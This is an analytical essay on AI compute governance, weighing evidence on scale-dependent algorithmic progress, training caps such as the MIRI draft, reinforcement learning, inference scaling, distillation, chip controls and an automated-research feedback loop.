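The largest model in these experiments had only 29 million parameters. By the formula C = 6ND, its training took about 2 × 10^17 FLOP, so the figures for 2023 are extrapolated to runs some 60,000 times larger. An extrapolation that long is sensitive to small errors in the exponents. When the team widened or narrowed the gap between the two exponents by 25 per cent, keeping the results at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, though the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of it. The team also found little earlier work on how to scale LSTMs, so better settings might have narrowed their measured disadvantage.

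The extrapolation has some independent support. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) estimated the transformer's advantage from the translation results in the paper that introduced the architecture. The best earlier model for translating English into French took 7.7 × 10^19 FLOP to train, and a transformer did at least as well with 3.3 × 10^18, about 23 times less. Another comparison gave an advantage of more than 50-fold. Both figures are lower than 77-fold but much higher than the 7.9-fold advantage in the smallest runs.

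Gundlach and colleagues may even understate how much of the algorithmic gains depends on scale. They assume a constant twofold gain from "mixture of experts", a design in which each token passes through only a few of the network's many parts, so a model can have more parameters without more computation per token. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from the research nonprofit Forethought, cites two papers with larger estimates. One estimates a 7-fold gain at 10^22 FLOP and the other a 20-fold gain at 10^20 FLOP, and in both the gain grows with compute.

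Anson Ho, who was first author on the 22,000-fold estimate, takes the new explanation seriously but calls the extrapolation heroic. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, he argues that better training data are also a major cause. He points out that models had recently improved without much growth in training compute, which scale-dependent methods can't easily explain.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, took a published model recipe and a public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained models on many combinations of the two with up to 10^19 FLOP. At that scale, the newer data reduced the compute needed for the same score on ten fairly easy tests by a factor of 12, and the newer recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. But careful filtering may matter less for large models, which have room to learn from almost everything.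 Patel and Han also warn that their runs may have been too small to show the full benefit of the newer recipes.

### What it takes to develop a method

Barnett examined how much compute researchers had used to develop 36 pretraining innovations that the developers of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 adopted. For each one, he added up the FLOP in all the experiments reported in the original paper and estimated the combined speed of the chips used.

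The experiments behind the transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on one machine with eight GPUs. Sixteen H100s running at 40 per cent of their rated speed could repeat them all in under two hours. Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible number of operations. Most of these are faster ways to do the same calculation, so researchers could check them without training a whole model. Some innovations, however, needed many chips at once. ZeRO, which saves memory when many chips train one model together, needed hardware as fast as about 50 H100s.

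Barnett then asked which innovations could have been developed under a cap on research compute. Limiting each project to the compute used to train GPT-2 would have ruled out only about half of them, as would limiting each project to eight H100s. He concluded that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

The limits in the MIRI draft are looser than either of these caps. According to Barnett's catalogue, 24 of the 36 projects used less than 10^22 FLOP in total, and none used as much as 10^24. The draft's limits apply to each training run, while Barnett's figures cover whole projects. Hoffmann and colleagues used 1.05 × 10^23 FLOP for their experiments on dividing a compute budget, but they trained more than 400 models, averaging about 2.6 × 10^20 FLOP each. The draft's limits on training would therefore have allowed most of this research.

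Barnett's count is weak evidence of how much progress the low-compute innovations produced. It counts the transformer the same as a minor adjustment, so half of the innovations could account for far more or far less than half of the gains. His figures also leave out failed experiments, earlier research that each project built on, and later tests at larger scale. Training Chinchilla, for example, took more than five times as much compute as the experiments that led to it. But the figures might overstate the compute needed, because researchers with plenty of it had little reason to use less.

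The compute used to develop an innovation has also been growing, by about 2.5-fold a year among projects that used a meaningful amount. If this continues, the median such project in 2028 will take 10^24 FLOP. Barnett thinks a cap at that level might then slow progress. But the trend doesn't show whether new ideas require more compute or whether researchers simply use what they have. Cheaper chips can't explain all the growth, since performance per dollar has risen only about 1.3-fold a year.

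### Discovering a method and benefiting from it

The two studies are compatible because discovering a method can take far less compute than benefiting fully from it. Sanderson and colleagues make this distinction explicitly. They call a method compute-dependent if its main benefits appear at large scale, even when its inventors found it in small experiments. The transformer is the clearest case. Other methods combine the two costs differently:

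| Method | Compute used to develop it | How the gain changes with scale |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 4 × 10^19 FLOP | Rises from 7.9-fold in small runs to hundreds-fold in large ones |
| Rotary encoding of word order | 9.6 × 10^19 FLOP | About 1.4-fold, with little sign of growth |
| Chinchilla's division of compute | 1.05 × 10^23 FLOP | Almost nothing at 10^20 FLOP, 3.7-fold at 1.3 × 10^22 |
| DeepSeek's mixture of experts | 1.19 × 10^23 FLOP | Disputed for this type of design: constant at about 2-fold, or larger and growing |

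Sanderson and colleagues also tested the distinction by training small language models of two sizes. Methods they expected to work at any scale gave a combined gain of up to 3.5-fold. Methods they classed as compute-dependent made the smaller models worse but roughly matched the baseline in the larger ones. The direction of this result fits their theory, but the experiment doesn't show how large an advantage these methods gain at larger scales. The researchers conclude that hardware controls might slow progress but would not stop it.

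Their results also suggest that researchers could easily abandon a valuable method because it looks useless in small tests. Multi-query attention, for example, reduces the memory a transformer needs. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, an article by the same researchers, recounts that the method's inventors tested it in 2019 mainly on small models, where memory was not a serious problem. Its value became clear only as models grew. Researchers may therefore need little compute to invent a method but much more to find out that it matters.

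Small experiments can also make a bad idea look good. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Forethought cites research in which filtering the training data helped small runs but became harmful once there was enough compute.

Chinchilla's division of compute took many expensive experiments to discover and helped little until training runs became very large. Byrnes thinks this is why the correction to Kaplan and colleagues' advice took until 2022. A strict cap on compute in 2020 might have prevented the discovery, but it would also have kept developers from the larger runs in which the discovery helped most.

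The same is true of many methods for connecting large clusters. Researchers need hundreds of chips to test them, so a limit on hardware could block the work, but a developer allowed only 16 chips has little need for the result. The transformer is a more worrying example for a cap, because researchers could discover something like it in small experiments and then use it in the largest run the law allowed.

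### What a cap would slow

Some measured algorithmic progress comes from existing methods whose advantage grows as training runs get larger. A compute cap would stop these gains immediately. If the largest permitted run stays the same size, for example, so does the transformer's advantage over an LSTM. The rate of progress at constant compute is therefore a better guide than the historical rate to how long a cap would remain effective.

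Using the first version of Gundlach and colleagues' figures, Forethought estimated that efficiency doubled about every 7 months as compute grew, but would have doubled only about every 13 months if compute had stayed at 10^18 FLOP. At the slower rate, the compute needed for a capability would take 3.6 years to fall tenfold, instead of about two. Even this slower rate is mostly due to the one-off switch to transformers.

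Patel and Han's estimate excludes that switch, since all their models are transformers. They found that data and model recipes together improved efficiency 1.57-fold a year, so a tenfold fall in the compute needed would take about five years. That rate could be too low for a cap at 10^24 FLOP, which allows runs 100,000 times larger than any of theirs. It could also be too high, because the researchers who made those improvements worked without a cap and could learn from much larger experiments.

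Forethought concludes that a cap on training would be more effective than supporters had assumed, and that this weakens the case for also restricting research. Scher and colleagues justify their restrictions partly by the estimate that compute needs fall threefold each year. If the rate is much lower when compute is held constant, they could restrict less research and still gain several years.

Even a slower rate would still undermine a cap meant to last for decades. At 1.57-fold a year, efficiency would grow about 8,000-fold in twenty years. That is far less than the 3.5 billion-fold growth at a threefold rate, but a training run at 10^22 FLOP could then match one that once needed nearly 10^26. The gains might run out before then. Patel and Han note that most of the data improvements they studied came from choosing better parts of the same archive of web pages, which developers can't keep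 doing indefinitely. Byrnes likewise thinks that improvements in how software uses a given chip have a limit, since a chip can't run at more than 100 per cent of its capacity.

Barnett instead thinks governments should combine caps with other measures, such as legal restrictions, because so much research needs so little compute. He also expects researchers under a cap to stop failing experiments earlier and look for methods that suit small systems. Past records would then understate what these researchers could achieve, since most of them come from people who could solve a problem by using more chips.

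If most algorithmic gains depend on scale, the opposite policy, in which governments slow algorithmic research but let compute grow, looks weaker. Forethought discusses one such proposal, which would let training runs grow from 10^26 FLOP to 10^32 by 2035. More compute makes scale-dependent methods easier to notice, so holding back algorithms while compute grows is harder than holding back both. If nobody had invented the transformer before 2026, even a clumsy version would by then have beaten an LSTM by so much that researchers could hardly have missed it.

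Research under a cap might also increase the incentive to break or leave a treaty, even if permitted models improved slowly. Forethought gives the example of a method that yields a threefold gain today and a hundredfold gain in much larger runs. If researchers found several such methods while the treaty was in force, the first government to defect would get more from each additional chip than anyone could have before the cap.

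The evidence doesn't rule out another discovery as important as the transformer, and developers could still gain a lot from one under a cap of 10^24 FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate that switching from LSTMs to transformers already made training 352 times more efficient at about a hundredth of that limit.

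## Capability gained after pretraining and at the time of use

How well a limit on training works also depends on what it counts. Estimates of a model's training compute usually cover only the final pretraining run, according to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article. They leave out earlier test runs and anything the developer does to the model afterwards. These omissions mattered little while pretraining took nearly all the compute. But since late 2024, developers have gained a lot of capability from reinforcement learning after pretraining, from long reasoning at the time of use, and from distillation.

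### Why GPT-5 probably took less compute than GPT-4.5

OpenAI used to increase training compute about 100-fold with each whole-numbered generation of GPT. At that rate, GPT-5's pretraining would have taken about 10^27 FLOP, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* But Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5. GPT-5 was still better at many useful tasks, such as coding and search.

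Until around September 2024, most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Developers then found ways to train models to reason at length, which cut the pretraining compute needed for a given performance by roughly a factor of ten. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer who would have spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could now get the same result with $20 million and $2 million. The factor of ten is a rough estimate from limited data, and it varies between benchmarks.

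A regulator ranking models by training FLOP would therefore have put GPT-5 below the model it replaced. Epoch AI expected this to be temporary. OpenAI had lacked the time, data and experimental compute to apply the new methods to a model as big as GPT-4.5. By one estimate, developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that pace, post-training compute would grow from 1 per cent of pretraining compute to the same amount in eight months, and any further growth would noticeably increase the total.

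The lower figure for GPT-5 also covers only the final training run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included.

### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning (RL), a model makes many attempts at a task such as a maths problem, software scores the results, and training adjusts the parameters to make successful attempts more likely. Each attempt may be thousands of tokens long, so much of the compute in RL is used to generate text.

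Early reasoning models needed little compute for reinforcement learning (RL). According to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), the RL for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1, took 100,000 chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market, or 3.75 per cent of the compute used for pretraining. A thousand chips could do it in about four days, and 16 chips in about eight and a half months. If pretraining took 3 × 10^24 FLOP, as Scher and colleagues estimate for DeepSeek-V3, the RL took about 1.1 × 10^23, just over the MIRI draft's limit on post-training.

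The philosopher Toby Ord thinks that developers have already made most of the cheap gains from RL. Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, compares two charts that OpenAI published with o1. Letting the model use 100 times more compute to answer raised its score on a mathematics competition from about 20 to 80 per cent. Using 100 times more compute for RL raised it only from about 33 to 66 per cent, half the slope on a logarithmic scale. To match a given increase in inference compute, a developer must therefore increase RL compute by the square of that factor:

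RL factor = (inference factor)²

By Ord's rule, matching the gain from 100 times more inference compute takes 10,000 times more RL compute. Other research suggests that 1,000 times more inference compute is worth about 100 times more pretraining compute, which was the usual increase between GPT generations. Under Ord's rule, an equivalent gain through RL alone would take a million times more RL compute.

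Those increases added little to total compute while RL was a tiny part of it. A tenfold increase in RL compute adds only 9 per cent to the total if RL starts at 1 per cent of pretraining compute, but multiplies the total by 5.5 if RL starts out equal to pretraining. A chart from xAI's launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested that the company was already using as much compute for RL as for pretraining. Ord (2025) estimates in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that Grok 4's post-training used about 10^26 FLOP, which would take 16 H100s running at 40 per cent of their rated speed roughly 500 years.

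Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects that Ord estimates his slopes from only a few points, and that better methods could change them. In one study, a newer RL method improved more than twice as steeply as an older one, although at much smaller scales than o1. OpenAI also had little reason to economise on RL when it cost so little. This is a fair objection to the exact figure of 10,000, but large-scale RL is still expensive. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* also found that methods that look better in small runs can do worse in large ones, so developers need chips to find good RL methods as well as to use them.

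### Longer reasoning at the time of use

A developer or user can also improve a finished model's answers by using more compute on each one. The model can write a longer chain of reasoning, try several approaches, or run as several copies that check one another's answers. None of this counts as training, because the model's parameters don't change. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that a small model with well-used inference compute can outperform a larger one on hard reasoning problems, but that the gains depend on the task and on how the system searches for and checks answers.

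The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how models' performance changed when they could use more tokens on each task. Raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million improved performance on software engineering tests by about 25 per cent. Models needed a budget of at least 10 million tokens to solve around 8 per cent of the cybersecurity tasks, and some of these took up to 50 million. Newer models gained more from larger budgets than older ones did, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*.

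AISI found that each doubling of the token budget adds roughly the same number of percentage points, so returns diminish. If going from 1 million to 10 million tokens adds 20 points, adding another 20 requires going to 100 million.

*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) found that four agent systems kept improving, but more and more slowly, as they were given more tokens, from 100,000 to 100 million. It rated their solutions on the Elo scale used in chess, where a 400-point lead means winning ten times as often as losing. The best of ten independent attempts beats a single attempt at those odds, so making ten times as many attempts always adds 400 points. Once a tenfold increase in tokens improves an agent by less than that, starting new sessions works better than prolonging the current one, provided someone can tell which answer is best. Separate sessions don't need fast connections between chips,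 so a user could spread them over many small sites.

Even very long reasoning on a single task takes little compute compared with training. DeepSeek-V3 uses about 7 × 10^18 FLOP to generate 100 million tokens. Sixteen H100s running at 40 per cent of their rated speed could do that in 20 minutes if the work can be split into parallel attempts. Chips usually run less efficiently when generating text, and long contexts add work, but even at a tenth of that speed the job would take just over three hours.

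Ord worries about what this means for training thresholds. In his example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP performs like one trained with 10^27 when it uses 10,000 times more inference compute. His paper on RL gives a rougher exchange rate of 1,000 times more inference for 100 times more training. At that rate, the model would perform like one trained with about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, still well above California's threshold. But such gains often stop after a few orders of magnitude, and getting past a plateau can take a lot of research.

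People can also easily overestimate how much recent progress came from longer reasoning. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that bigger tasks take more tokens, just as they take people more hours. The extra tokens a model uses on a week-long project, compared with an hour's work, don't necessarily make it more capable at each step. Redwood Research suspects that most progress in 2025 made models better at a given cost relative to human labour, with exceptions such as gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad. If so, a limit on training would have missed less of that year's progress than the rise in token use suggests.

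Ord wants to keep training thresholds, because models trained with more compute also benefit from long reasoning and will probably remain the most capable. He suggests adding a lower threshold, perhaps 10^24 FLOP, for models post-trained to reason at length. He also wants regulators to test models with large inference budgets. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) supports such testing, finding that tests with small budgets miss some of what models can do and may miss more as models improve.

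### Distillation

To distil a model, a developer has that model, the teacher, answer many questions and then trains a smaller model, the student, to reproduce the answers. The answers can include the teacher's reasoning, so the student learns how to reach a solution without discovering the method by trial and error.

Training the student can take very little compute. The previous estimate of about 8 × 10^20 FLOP to distil R1 into a 32-billion-parameter model left out the compute R1 used to generate the 4 billion tokens of answers. That adds about 3 × 10^20 FLOP, for a total of about 1.1 × 10^21. Sixteen H100s could do all of this in two days, and the total is about a ninth of the amount that would require permission under the MIRI draft.

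But somebody must first train the teacher, and Epoch AI asks whether that compute should count toward the student's total. A cap on all new models would indirectly limit distillation by preventing developers from building better teachers, but it wouldn't affect teachers that already exist. Distilled models also tend to do better on benchmarks than in general use, so their scores may exaggerate how much capability has passed to the student.

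Distillation could take a model beyond its original teacher if developers combined it with long reasoning. They would let a model reason at length to get better answers, train a new model to give those answers quickly, and repeat the process with the new model. Ord describes how DeepMind did this with AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go. The program played 25,000 games at a time against itself, using a search through possible moves to improve its play, and then trained its neural network to predict the results of the search. Within three days it was winning by 100 games to nil against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. The final program had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search. Its rating without search was 3,055, close to those of the best human players, which are in the low 3,000s.

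Go has a clear winner, so it is easy to tell whether an answer is good. Answers are similarly easy to judge in mathematics and programming, but not in much other work. Ord noted in October 2025 that companies had not yet been seen to make the full cycle work for language models, and he thought it might stall quickly. Every cycle would also use chips to generate answers and train the next model.

### A cap on training and control of chips

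People often treat a cap on training compute and control of chip stocks as one policy, but they respond differently to these changes. Ignoring experiments, a model's lifetime compute is roughly:

total = 6ND + R + 2NT

The first term, 6ND, is the compute for pretraining a model with N parameters on D tokens. R is post-training compute, and the last term is the compute needed to generate T tokens in use. A cap on pretraining limits only 6ND. A broader cap can include R, and the EU's AI Act already counts compute used for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic training data, but neither cap limits T. A limit on the number of chips restricts all the computing their owner can do in a year, including experiments, which took most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*.

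Ord's rough figures for a GPT-4-level model are 10^12 parameters, 10^13 training tokens and 1,000 tokens per answer. By the formula above, the model would use as much compute to produce 30 billion answers as it did in pretraining. If answers were 30 times longer, as they were in one early reasoning model that Ord examined, it would take only a billion answers to use that much. Serving many people with long reasoning therefore takes a lot of chips, and a government that controls those chips keeps much of its influence.

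| Source of capability | Cap on pretraining alone | Cap on all training | Control of chip stocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Misses it | Counts it | Limits large-scale use |
| Long reasoning in use | Misses it | Misses it | Limits the number of long tasks, but not a few tasks on small clusters |
| Distillation | Counts only the student's pretraining, if any | Can count the student's training and the teacher's answers | Does little, since few chips are enough |
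| Models already released | Too late | Can forbid further training | Limits use on large clusters |

Chip control also limits how many copies of a model can work at once. If a model needs 100 times more inference compute to reach a dangerous level of capability, a given stock of chips can run only a hundredth as many copies at that level. A company would have fewer automated workers, and anyone who stole the model would still need chips to run it. But someone who wants help with a single weapon needs only a few good answers, and long reasoning lets more models provide them.

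Monitoring chips doesn't by itself limit capability gained after pretraining or at the time of use. To limit it, governments must also restrict how many chips an owner has or what the owner does with them, and the MIRI draft mostly restricts training. Inference also doesn't need one huge data centre, and Ord expects it to make data-centre monitoring, customer checks and export controls less effective. The MIRI draft would work better here than a system that monitored only the largest sites, because it covers clusters as small as 16 H100s.

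### Why controls on inference would be more invasive

Under the MIRI draft, inspectors would first check whether chips were running existing models or training new ones, and could often leave users' conversations unread. If an existing model could cause a catastrophe, inspectors would also need to know which model a chip was running and perhaps what people were asking it to do. Scher and colleagues therefore say that controls on inference "would require more invasive measures".

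Inference is also harder to monitor because a finished model may run in thousands of places, while a large training run is a single project. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, say that monitoring inference requires knowing about every copy of the model. They suggest keeping the model's parameters locked inside a secure data centre and watching that centre closely. Their method for preventing large training runs would be much less intrusive. It would limit the data flowing into and out of a group of, say, 128 chips, leaving enough bandwidth for text but too little for the group to join a larger training run. The method deliberately allows inference, so it would not prevent dangerous uses of it.

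Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan may rely too heavily on the assumption that training will remain the main source of capability, and they describe OpenAI's reasoning models as an early sign of change. In 2025 they thought the agreement would probably be sufficient if governments adopted it soon, but they warned that a new method could, with little notice, make much better use of inference or fine-tuning. That is a serious weakness in a plan meant to last for decades, although chip registration would give governments a starting point if they had to add controls on inference.

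### Models that anyone can download

A training cap can't undo training that has already happened. Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, people can store them on ordinary drives, where a chip register can't find every copy, and run the smaller models on their own computers. No plausible register of large clusters would include all those computers. The best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier on several measures, according to *Epoch AI's top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*.

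Users can also improve a model after its release by giving it more time to reason, connecting it to better tools or training it further. The original developer can't withdraw it if it becomes dangerous.

Chip control still affects how widely people can use these models. A model that needs hours of computation for each task is less useful to someone with one graphics card than an equally capable model that answers at once. Ord therefore expects open models to matter somewhat less if progress comes mainly from long reasoning. This somewhat reduces the concern about mass use, but not the concern about an attacker who can wait hours for a single task.

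### The falling price of a given result

A limit on chips restrains people less as models become cheaper to run. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls 5- to 10-fold a year. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used 43 million output tokens to score about 27 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems. That December, GPT-5.2 needed only 5 million to reach the same score. Token use therefore fell at a rate of about 25-fold a year, but GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell about 3-fold in eight months, or 5-fold a year.

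Neither figure measures the change in FLOP, which is what matters for a limit on chips. A token from a larger model takes more computation, and a price also reflects the cost of chips and the seller's profit. Epoch AI now considers its earlier estimate of price trends poor evidence because the estimate left out reasoning models and may have favored models prepared for the tests.

Ord focuses instead on the cost of getting the best available performance, which he expects to rise by orders of magnitude as developers rely on longer reasoning. That cost can rise even as the cost of any given task falls. In Epoch AI's example, a task that costs $50,000 when AI first manages it would cost $500 two years later at the faster rate, while the newest and hardest tasks could still be very expensive. Long reasoning may therefore delay the spread of a dangerous capability without preventing it.

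Epoch AI cautions that the fall in cost may slow, since very small models may never manage long, varied tasks however well developers distil them. But if the trend continues, it could weaken control of chips much as better training methods weaken a cap. If prices follow costs, and hardware performance per dollar doubles every two years, better hardware accounts for about a 1.4-fold fall each year. Better models and software account for the remaining 3.5- to 7-fold fall. After two years of such improvements in models and software, 16 unregistered H100s could do work that once took between 200 and 800.

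## AI systems that speed up AI research

People have made most algorithmic improvements so far, with growing help from AI. If AI systems could do the research themselves, better algorithms would allow the same chips to run more automated researchers, who could then find still better algorithms. This feedback loop is the hardest problem for any policy based on chips because it would not need more of them.

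### How the loop works

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, imagine an AI system that can replace any remote worker in AI research. They use a toy model with a fixed number of chips to show two ways events could unfold.

At first, the chips run one automated researcher, which writes one paper a month. Each paper lets AI run on less computing power. The first two papers halve the amount needed, so after two months the same chips run two researchers. But researchers find the easy improvements first, so the next doubling takes more papers. If it takes six, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months. Progress slows because the number of papers needed triples each time, while the number of researchers only doubles.

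Now suppose that the second doubling takes only three papers and the third takes four and a half. These take 1.5 months and about 1.1 months. Each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the last, so infinitely many of them would fit into eight months:

2 + 1.5 + 1.125 + … = 2 / (1 − 0.75) = 8

Eth and Davidson distinguish the two cases by a single number, r, the returns to software research. It is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research doubles. They count an improvement in capability as a doubling if it helps research as much as running twice as many copies of the AI would. The loop accelerates if r is greater than 1, meaning that each doubling of cumulative research more than doubles what the chips can do. Each software doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before, but the workforce has doubled, so it takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long.

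Suppose the first doubling takes a month. With r = 3, the next ones take 19, 12 and 7.6 days. With r = 0.7, they take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Progress slows in the second case, but software still improves about 30-fold in the first 300 days. If training efficiency improved as much, a system that had needed 3 × 10^25 FLOP would fit under the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 within a year. A compute cap could therefore fail even if progress never accelerated. The one-month figure is illustrative, but Eth and Davidson expect fast early progress because companies could run many times more automated researchers than there are leading human ones.

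With a fixed set of chips, r must eventually fall to zero. Eth and Davidson doubt that this point is close. They estimate that the human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, or roughly 10^24 FLOP over a person's first 30 years, while the largest training runs in early 2025 used nearly 10^26. The estimate is rough and leaves out whatever evolution contributed. But the MIRI draft also sets its cap at 10^24 FLOP, so human-level AI may still be possible under the cap if algorithms improve enough.

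### Estimates of the returns to research

Researchers can estimate r before such systems exist by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of human research effort. For algorithms in general, Eth and Davidson use a median improvement of 28 per cent a year on large problems. They divide this by the growth in the number of American programmers and computer science graduates, about 7 per cent a year, to get an r of 4, which they warn is especially uncertain.

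Epoch AI's researchers have produced more careful estimates for particular fields. Eth and Davidson collect several, and Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, adds one for language models:

| Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 0.5–1.1 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | Not given |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
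| Reinforcement learning (data needed) | 1.6 | Not given |
| Language models | 1.9 | 1.1–3.2 |
| Solvers for logical constraints | 3.5 | Not given |

Eth and Davidson's overall guess is that r is between about 1 and 4, partly because they think most of these estimates miss improvements in post-training and in capability, each of which might double r. Those adjustments are informal, and without them several of the estimates are close enough to 1 that the true value could be above or below it. According to Tadepalli's comparison, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) uses a central value of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

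A more serious problem is that these estimates, like estimates of algorithmic progress in general, come from years when compute was growing. Eth and Davidson accept that r could be significantly lower once the number of chips stops growing.

### Why experiments could hold back the loop

Automated researchers might produce endless ideas, but a company still has to find out which ones work, often by training models. Economists describe such a combination of inputs with a production function:

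F(L, K) = (αL^ρ + (1 − α)K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

F is research output, L is research labour (human or AI), K is the compute available for experiments, and α is the weight on labour. The elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), measures how easily labour can replace compute.

Take α = 0.5 and start from L = K = 1, so output is also 1. If σ = 0.5, then ρ = −1 and the function becomes:

F = 1 / (0.5/L + 0.5/K)

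As labour grows without limit, 0.5/L approaches zero and output approaches 2, so even infinitely many automated researchers would only double research output. If σ = 1, the function becomes L^0.5 × K^0.5, and a hundredfold rise in labour gives ten times the output. If σ = 2, the same rise gives about thirty times the output.

| Research labour, with K = 1 | Output at σ = 0.5 | Output at σ = 1 | Output at σ = 2 |
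|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 2.00 | 100 | 2,550 |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, put this function into an equation for the speed of algorithmic progress:

Ȧ = θ × A^φ × F(L, K)^λ

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, Ȧ is the rate at which it rises, and θ is a constant. The exponent φ captures how past progress affects the difficulty of making more, and λ is below 1 if people or AI systems working in parallel duplicate one another's work. Once AI can do the research, L grows along with A, because better algorithms let the same chips run more copies. The condition for runaway progress then depends on σ:

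- If σ is above 1, φ + λ must exceed 1. This is the same condition as r > 1, with r = λ/(1 − φ).
- If σ is exactly 1, φ + αλ must exceed 1, so r must be above 1/α. With equal weights on labour and compute, r must be above 2.
- If σ is below 1, φ must exceed 1. Progress would then accelerate even with a fixed human staff, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

Nearly all the estimates of r in the earlier table are above 1, but only one is above 2, and that one is for a kind of program that has little to do with modern AI. So the loop could fail even if chips and researchers were fairly good substitutes.

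### Two estimates that point in opposite directions

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper over that decade relative to researchers' pay. A company that can easily replace labour with compute should respond by buying much more compute per employee. In their equation, a 1 per cent rise in wages relative to the price of compute raises the ratio of compute to staff by σ per cent.

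The first estimate of σ was 2.58, which suggests that chips and researchers can readily replace each other. Whitfill and Wu then changed one assumption, because experiments may have to grow along with frontier models to reveal anything useful about them. The second version counts how many near-frontier experiments a company can afford. The price of each experiment rose faster than wages, yet companies spent a growing share of their money on experiments, as they would if researchers could achieve little without them. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

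Whitfill and Wu's data can't show which version is right. They have only 27 observations, one for each company in each year, and their staff numbers include people who do no research. They also assume that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, nine times as much as the final training runs. A constant error in this ratio would not distort σ, but a ratio that changed over the decade could, and Whitfill and Wu say that their second estimate might then be badly wrong.

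Eth and Davidson think automated researchers could find ways around a shortage of chips. Better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. Small experiments can also help predict how large models will behave, as when OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from runs with less than a thousandth of its compute. With plenty of automated researchers, a company could check every experiment for bugs before running it and stop it as soon as the result was clear. It could also put more effort into prompts and software tools, which take little compute to test. Efficiency gains could shorten training runs, so that the months it takes to train each new model wouldn't hold up the cycle of AI systems helping to build better ones.

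If experiments have to be close in scale to frontier models, reducing the compute they need doesn't let a company run more of them, because a method that halves the compute for an experiment also doubles the effective size of the next frontier model. Learning from small runs is a better way to deal with limited compute, but small tests have misled researchers before.

If the best methods work only at large scale, a freeze on training compute could stop the loop in another way. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example, in which capability C depends on algorithms A and training compute T:

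C = min(A, T) × T

If T is frozen, better algorithms increase capability only until A reaches T, so capability can never exceed T², however many automated researchers there are. But developers may have looked for methods that suit large runs because they expected to do large runs, and a freeze would change that expectation.

Forethought adds that each scale of compute may have its own methods to discover. A loop that began with training runs at 10^32 FLOP might find many improvements that were out of reach at 10^27 FLOP. If so, letting chips accumulate for another decade could make a later loop much stronger.

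### Whether the loop sustains itself yet

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop is already strong enough to keep accelerating with no growth in chips or human staff. In their model, it is if this product exceeds 1:

returns to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of efficiency on capability

They set the returns to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both seem to have grown about threefold a year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is based on the scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must double research effort, so each point must raise it by about 15 per cent.

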